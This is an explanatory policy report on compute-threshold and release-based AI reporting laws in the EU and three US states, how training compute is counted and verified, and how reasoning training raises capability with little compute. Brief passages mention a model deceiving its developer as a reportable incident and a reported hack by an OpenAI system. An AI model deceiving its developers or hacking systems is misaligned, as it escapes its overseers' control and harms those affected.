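# Whether AI reporting rules built on training compute and public release will keep working as AI methods change

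## Reporting triggers and what they assume about how AI is built

AI reporting rules are laws and orders that require a company to tell a public authority or the public about an advanced AI model it is building or offering for use. The United States adopted such a rule in 2023 and later dropped it. The European Union and three American states have since passed their own. Every such rule needs a reporting trigger, which is a condition that makes the duty apply. Legislators have relied mainly on two: the amount of computation used to train a model, and the model's release to people outside the company. A trigger set at an amount of training computation is called a compute threshold.

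The training compute and public release triggers both fit the way companies built AI in about 2023, when making a model more capable nearly always required a bigger training run. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable. Some add little to the compute that the rules count, and some produce systems that a company uses for months before anyone outside can. How much governments still learn from the reports depends on the details of the triggers.

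### Who files what

In the United States, companies file mostly with states because Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by September 2026 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's design.

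Suppose a company with two billion dollars in yearly revenue starts training a model in New York in March 2027 and plans to use twice the computing power at which the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* begins to apply. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, the company is a "frontier developer" from the day training starts, because the definition covers anyone who "intends to use" that much computing power. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it is also a "large frontier developer", which brings heavier duties. It must already have a disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but the statute doesn't require it to include anything about the model.

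Training ends in July, and the company's staff start using the model in their own work. Every three months the company sends the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. When the company puts the model on sale in December, or earlier, it must publish a transparency report on its website with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. So the first document the law requires about this specific model can appear nine months after training began, and officials may see it no earlier than the public does.

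Incident reports have separate deadlines. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", while California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The California reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

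The EU requires companies to notify the European Commission earlier, within two weeks of crossing its training compute threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Rijo also reports that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute examine some models before release, by voluntary agreement with the companies.

### How developers build and run a model

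Development begins with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. Everything after it is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem in many steps before it answers.

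Running the finished model is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Many products add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold can turn a model that only produces text into an agent that edits files, runs programs and checks its own results.

A FLOP, the unit for counting training computation, is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a chip's speed, the number of these operations it performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares total computation to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations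 would take about a thousand A100s a year, and 10^26 would take about ten thousand. These estimates leave out the time that chips spend waiting in real training runs.

The stages differ greatly in how much computation they use. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much computation as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. A single inference request takes far less than a training run. But a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, and its lifetime inference computation, which a training threshold doesn't count, can exceed training by several orders of magnitude, according to the law-journal article.

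### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Compute threshold | What the company reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line; later, serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Training under way or planned; security of the weights; results of safety tests | Issued October 2023, since revoked |
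| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much as in California, but incidents within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Much as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

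President Biden's order called for the earliest report of the five because it covered training runs that a company had only planned. It also had a separate clause on large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's dates come from Center Forward (2026). The New York State Senate's online code gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date for the whole RAISE Act.

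Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, postpones only two duties to 2028, the published safety framework and the outside audit. One passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that most of the duties are postponed, but release reports, 72-hour incident reports and quarterly summaries on internal use have no later start date. Throughout 2027, a large developer must therefore summarize, at release, the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have.

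By June 2025, twelve developers had disclosed 33 models that reached the European threshold, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Rijo cites. Far fewer were above the American states' threshold of 10^26, which is ten times higher. Bailey (2026), comparing the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

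### The case for counting computation

Heim and Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for these thresholds. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if people misuse it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Training compute is therefore a rough indicator of risk.

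Training compute is also convenient for a regulator. Chips are expensive, so developers of large models plan their training runs closely and can estimate the total compute before they begin. The total is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. Developers have little reason to cut compute just to stay under the threshold, because with a given training method that also makes the model weaker. The threshold also spares small developers, because few of them could afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million and those for a 10^25 run about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

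Supporters of compute thresholds grant that testing what each model can do would track risk better. But such tests are harder, and nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. An essay in the online publication Transformer, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, adds that without a cheap way to choose which models to test, a government would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, which large companies can afford and startups cannot.

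### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, similarly worried that a fixed threshold would miss smaller models that reached concerning capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* still described the same problem, that a line drawn too broadly includes harmless models and one drawn too narrowly misses dangerous ones.

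Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They say computation correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but because none of these correlations is perfect, they call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. They also report that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1% would total 2.02 × 10^25, about a fifth of the American threshold. With gains that large, it could perform like a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations or more. Training methods also improve. The law-journal article cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling computation every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about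 two and a half years.

They reply to Hooker that the threshold should act only as an initial filter, picking out models for closer study, and that the results of that study should determine what precautions a company must take. Rules in other fields use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to determine which online platforms must assess their risks, although the number of users does not itself measure harm.

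This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of such a model has only to complete some tests and paperwork. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage, where somebody might have noticed the mistake. Heim and Koessler expected any break in the link between computation and risk to come gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other measures. The Transformer essay, which already took OpenAI's reasoning model o1 into account, suggested counting reinforcement learning or even inference, or covering any model that performs like those above the threshold. The essay itself calls this "a bit of a fudge". The three state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward their 10^26 threshold, but not inference.

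### Three assumptions in the rules

The rules assume that most of a system's capability comes from one large training run, so the size of that run is a fair guide to how capable the system is. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, arguing that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter and happens too often to measure.

The reporting triggers also focus on the model itself. California's statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, ties its duties to a "foundation model" and the computation used to produce it. A better scaffold or a larger inference budget may change what the model can accomplish, but it changes neither the model nor the computation that produced it.

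Finally, the triggers assume that risk starts at release. All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and the transparency report is due at that point. The drafters made some allowance for risk before release. New York and Illinois ask for quarterly summaries on internal use, and the safety frameworks must also address it. But the summaries cover only the assessments the company chose to make.

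### Three ways a trigger can fail

Nobody has to file a report if the model is below the threshold or the event falls outside the statute's definitions. In 2026, for example, California's SB 53 did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Only wider coverage would fix this kind of failure.

A trigger may also fire late, after the capability is already in use. The relevant delay runs from the day the company could first use the capability to the day the authority learns of it. In the hypothetical New York case, staff had the model in July and the transparency report came out in December. The quarterly summaries might have shortened this five-month delay, depending on what the company had assessed and how much it wrote down.

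Even if a trigger fires on time, a report can be honest and still misdescribe what the AI can do. For example, a company might test a model with no tools and one attempt at each question, and report the scores accurately, while its customers run the same model in a scaffold that allows hundreds of attempts. A lower threshold or an earlier deadline would not fix this. The report would have to cover the system as people use it, and the company would have to update the report when the system changed.

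## The EU's rule for counting a model's training computation

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which computation its developer has to count, and the EU has published detailed rules on this. Its AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

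The Act explains the word "cumulative" only in a recital, an explanatory passage in its preamble. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain it in more detail. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

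The counting rules of July 2025 still appear to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one passage and to July 2026 in another, but the criteria it gives match the 2025 text. The threshold of 10^25 is less settled. The European Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still listed it as under review in May 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

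### What counts and what does not

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training computation. The Commission chose a much wider rule, under which a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of computation that counts and computation that doesn't.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
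| Generating synthetic (model-written) training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what the staff learn from them | No |
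| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission sets a lower threshold for treating a model as "general-purpose": the model must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The count for this threshold is narrower and includes only computation that directly updates the weights. One model can therefore have two correct totals, only one of which includes the computation used to generate synthetic data.

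Providers may estimate the total by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An estimate near the threshold can therefore fall on the wrong side of it. For example, a company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 does not have to give notice, although the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25.

### When the notice is due

Providers have two weeks to give notice, counted from the day the model crosses the threshold or the day they know it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training starts, so they may have to give notice before the model exists.

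If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider has to keep tracking the model's computation throughout its life. The Commission treats everything the same company later does to the model as part of its development, so each new round of training adds to the total. A company could argue that training after release doesn't count, because the recital refers to work done "prior to deployment".

The notice must give the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider arrived at it. It covers capability only if the provider argues that its model is too weak to belong in the systemic-risk class. In that case it should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and the Commission advises adding the architecture, training techniques and expected use of tools. As a result, the notices with the most information about capability come from companies arguing that their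 models' capabilities are modest. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also submit two fuller documents, a safety framework and a model report, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in the class. This lets the Commission cover models below the computation threshold, but only after someone notices them.

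### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the design of the model. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a parameter being one of the numbers that make up the weights. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Two operations forward and four backward make six:

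C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission's first example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. D counts a token each time the model trains on it, so in another example, 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as 10 trillion.

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For those, P has to be the number of active parameters, the ones each token uses, because the Commission's more general rule multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

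The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the Commission cites for the formula, ignore attention when the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. The Commission's footnote uses the number of parameters in this test instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, since practically every language model would pass. For a model with a width of 8,000, attention adds about 4% to the formula's total when the texts are 4,000 tokens long, and more than doubles it when they are 128,000 tokens long.

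The other method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the utilization, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

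### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model with enough detail to try both methods. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the same as the H100's, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. An outsider has to assume what share of the peak speed the chips reached during training.

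| Method | Assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Parameters and tokens | All 671 billion parameters (wrong for this design) | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Chips and time | 16-bit peak, 35% utilization | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chips and time | 16-bit peak, 50% utilization | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chips and time | 8-bit peak, 35% utilization | 6.6 × 10^24 |
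| Chips and time | 8-bit peak, 50% utilization | 9.5 × 10^24 |

The two methods agree at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, which is plausible for a run of this size. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in the American state laws. The later training stages in DeepSeek's report add less than 5% to the chip-hours. By this count, V3 would not have required a notice to the European Commission.

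The conclusion is fairly safe even if DeepSeek left something out. To reach 10^25 with synthetic data, the company would have needed another 6.7 × 10^24 operations. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model of V3's size would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as V3 trained on.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying. DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications in 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching to 8-bit doesn't change the total for a given model and dataset, but it lets the same chips do up to twice as many operations in an hour. Someone who combines the 8-bit peak with a utilization figure measured against the 16-bit peak will get double the right answer. With that combination, the estimate for V3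 is 5% below the threshold at the 50% utilization the Commission uses in its examples, and would cross it at 53%. Even without the precision problem, raising the assumed utilization from 35% to 50% increases the result by 43%, which is more than the permitted error.

A developer knows its own utilization and can avoid these mistakes. The table mainly shows how wrong an outsider's estimate could be, or how much freedom a developer has to choose a convenient assumption, when the only established facts are the number of chips and the hours they ran.

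### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model normally takes on none of the provider's duties. Under the Commission's criterion, it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For DeepSeek's V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or 890,000 H800-hours at DeepSeek's rate. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

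The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. A modifier that reaches it has to document only the modification, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is one too, and the modifier must send its own notice.

The rule can also leave nobody responsible for a model above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second, unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is 22% of the original, less than one-third, so the second company is not a provider, and the first company's total remains below the threshold. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly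 changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk. But the Commission would then be judging the result instead of the computation, which the threshold was meant to avoid. Reasoning training makes such cases more likely, since it can change a model a great deal with little computation.

### Why the total is becoming harder to define

When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training computation, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. How the rest was defined therefore made little difference to a model's total. Developers have since moved computation into activities surrounding the training run, so the total now depends much more on which of those activities count.

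Synthetic data is the clearest case. The EU counts the computation used to generate it, whereas President Biden's 2023 order did not. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much computation as phi-4's pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. If synthetic data added the same 25% to a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU rule and 8.5 × 10^24 under the US order. Epoch AI's estimates of training computation also leave out synthetic data, so its count of models above 10^25 FLOP, the best-known public one, may be too low by the EU's definition.

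The EU's rule is hard to apply to synthetic data. The computation used to generate such data is not counted if the data is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. A developer could therefore bring a model below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, without changing what the model can do. A company that buys text generated by another company's model must estimate the computation behind each token, even though the seller may never have disclosed the model's size. Developers also use models to generate more than text. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers used other models to build practice environments for it, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. It is hard to say which part of that work a FLOP count should include.

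A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Building one can require millions of sample answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU excludes the training of reward models from the total, but its list of exclusions does not mention running them, which plainly contributes to the capabilities of the model in training. Even careful companies might therefore differ on whether to count it. They might also differ on whether to count all the compute used to generate answers. A model in reinforcement learning can write many attempts for every one that changes its weights, and a developer who applies the 6 × P × D formula only to the tokens used for updates will miss the others.

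Whether discarded work counts depends on its purpose. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. If it runs a synthetic data experiment that fails and throws away the results, none of that computation counts, because only people learned from it. This exemption assumes that people apply the lessons themselves, so its wording doesn't clearly cover AI agents that run the experiments and write the next model's training code.

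A developer can merge two trained models by averaging their weights, with almost no computation, but the merged model's total includes the computation used to train both. Merging two models at 6 × 10^24 each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25, over the threshold, without any further training. If both were built from the same base model, the developer must also decide whether to count the base model's training once or twice. Counting it once seems sensible, but the Commission does not address the point. If the developer instead trained a new model on the outputs of those two, the computation used to train them would not count, because they would be teacher models.

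Together, these choices can change a total by more than the 30% error that the Commission allows. A regulator who receives a figure such as 1.1 × 10^25 therefore needs the description of how it was calculated as much as the figure itself.

### How an outsider could check a reported total

The EU, the United States under the 2023 order and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the three had an independent technical way to verify those figures. Four kinds of check are possible in principle, and some are much closer to use than others.

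A document audit is the simplest check. Providers must keep technical documentation on the architecture, the training process and data, the computing resources and the energy consumption, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules. An auditor can then check whether the numbers are consistent. An H800 draws up to 700 watts, so V3's 2.664 million chip-hours should correspond to at most about 1.9 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A company that reported much higher electricity use would have to explain the difference. A few experts could do such an audit today. It would show only that the documents agree with one another, so a developer that left an entire training run out of all of them could pass. Open-source models are also exempt from this documentation duty unless they are in the systemic-risk class, so the documents needed to confirm that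 an open model is just under the threshold may not exist.

Cloud companies keep chip-hour records independently of the developer. For billing, they already log which chips a customer used, for how long and with what network connections, and Ansari rates this method as deployable now. A run's computation cannot exceed the number of chip-hours multiplied by the chip's peak speed. For V3's pre-training, that limit is 9.5 × 10^24 at 16-bit precision, just below the European threshold, but 1.9 × 10^25 at 8-bit, which is above it. The records therefore could not clear V3 unless the auditor also knew the precision. A dishonest developer could avoid this check by using its own data centers, which no cloud company bills for, or by dividing the run among several providers. Records covering all of a company's chips would close part of that gap.

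A developer might also disguise training as some other job. Ansari reports that software monitoring power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Chips could in principle count the computation themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters, but they exist for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari cites estimates that tamper-resistant meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

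Saved training snapshots would let an inspector connect chips to a particular run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in memory. The developer would keep a training transcript with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The inspector would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the developer to match each one to a declared run, and repeat short stretches of training to check whether one saved version leads to the next.

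Sampling works well here because large runs occupy many chips for a long time. If a secret run took up 1% of a company's chip-time and the inspector examined 300 fingerprints drawn at random, the chance of missing the run would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The scheme is still a research design, and it would require new firmware, a great deal of storage and a register of who owns which chips, since a run on unregistered chips would leave the inspector no fingerprints to find.

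The weak point is that a developer could forge the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes a protocol in which the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it can't search afterwards for an order that fits a false transcript. The verifier then retrains selected segments. A test that needs less computation relies on a model doing temporarily better on examples it has just seen. If a developer lists data it never used, the saved weights won't show that improvement on those examples.

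A successful check is good evidence of which data produced the model and how much computation went into updating its weights. Repeating 1% of V3's pre-training would take about 27,000 chip-hours, which is affordable, but the verifier also needs data and code that companies guard closely. Small additions to the data can still go undetected, and the published experiments used language models far smaller than those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari's survey places cryptographic proof of training, its closest category to this check, among the least mature methods.

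Snapshots and transcripts would verify only the part of the European total that comes from updating the weights, which is roughly what 6 × P × D measures. They would not verify the computation used to generate synthetic data. That work looks much like serving customers at the chip level, and a transcript would contain the ten samples the developer kept but not the 90 it threw away. An auditor would again have to rely on documents and chip-hours for that portion.

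### What the AI Office has demanded since August 2026

Companies have had to submit these notices since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, demand access to a model for testing, require measures against risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The office says it still prefers "technical compliance dialogues", the informal exchanges it has held with companies since 2025.

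The office has few people for anything more ambitious. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office used its power to request information almost immediately. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in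 the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, which covered safety, security and how the companies train their models.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the most detailed public account of the questions, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She described questions about how companies protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A separate, larger set of questions concerned copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine. The interview does not cover training computation, so it is unclear whether the AI Office has yet asked any company to back up its total.

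## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: capability from reasoning training

Reinforcement learning and pre-training operations count equally toward a model's compute total, but a reinforcement learning operation can add far more to the model's capabilities. The first prominent example was o1, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described its training in much more detail.

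### How reasoning training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the base version of DeepSeek's V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They first turned it into a model called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 solutions to each.
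2. A program scored every solution. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for code it ran a set of tests. Solutions in the required format also earned credit.
3. The program compared each score with the other scores for the same question.
4. Training changed the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

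The comparison in the third part uses a simple formula:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is a solution's score, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 solutions to the question. Suppose four solutions are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0. Each right one gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly toward the few successes. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of questions that the model solves only some of the time.

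DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero how to reason, and scored its solutions only on their answers and format. The solutions nevertheless grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempted solutions. Epoch AI gives a rise from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, a period that ends just before step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length and accuracy jumped.

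### Why so little computation adds so much

Epoch AI put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3's pre-training computation. DeepSeek's own figures suggest much less. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which is 3.8% of the 2.664 million that V3's pre-training took. Chips also do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of the time generating text. Epoch AI later assumed that they reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed, against 15 to 35% in pre-training. At 5 to 20% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have used between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.5 to 2% of V3's pre-training computation.

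Part of the explanation is that V3's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more common. Another part is that reasoning training started from almost no computation. Capability tends to grow with the logarithm of computation, so the gain depends on the factor by which a developer multiplies it. Adding 2% to pre-training is a negligible increase, but the same amount of computation is enough for several tenfold increases in reasoning training.

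The training also lets a model make good use of much longer reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to reasoning that ran about 30 times longer, which takes extra computation every time someone uses the model.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training teaches a model anything new. Some argue that it mainly makes a model choose solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, an evaluator could discover much of the capability in advance by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence against this view. The model's average score and its best score over several attempts at each task both rose throughout reinforcement learning, so it also learned to solve problems it had previously missed on every attempt.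 This is one company's result for one coding model, but it suggests that testing a base model would not reliably substitute for testing the finished one.

### From GPT-4o to o1 and GPT-5

Epoch AI compared o1-high, which is o1 set to think for a long time, with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI estimates that o1's additional training used less than 10% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

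OpenAI has confirmed neither the base model nor the computation, and Epoch AI describes both figures as its best guesses. The guess about the base model has some support from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, which reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base. The comparison also combines the effects of training and longer thinking. DeepSeek's gains are better documented and similar in size. From V3 to R1, scores rose from 39% to 80% on AIME and from 59% to 72% on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, scores rose only from 42% to 49% because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

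By 2025, better models no longer necessarily used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

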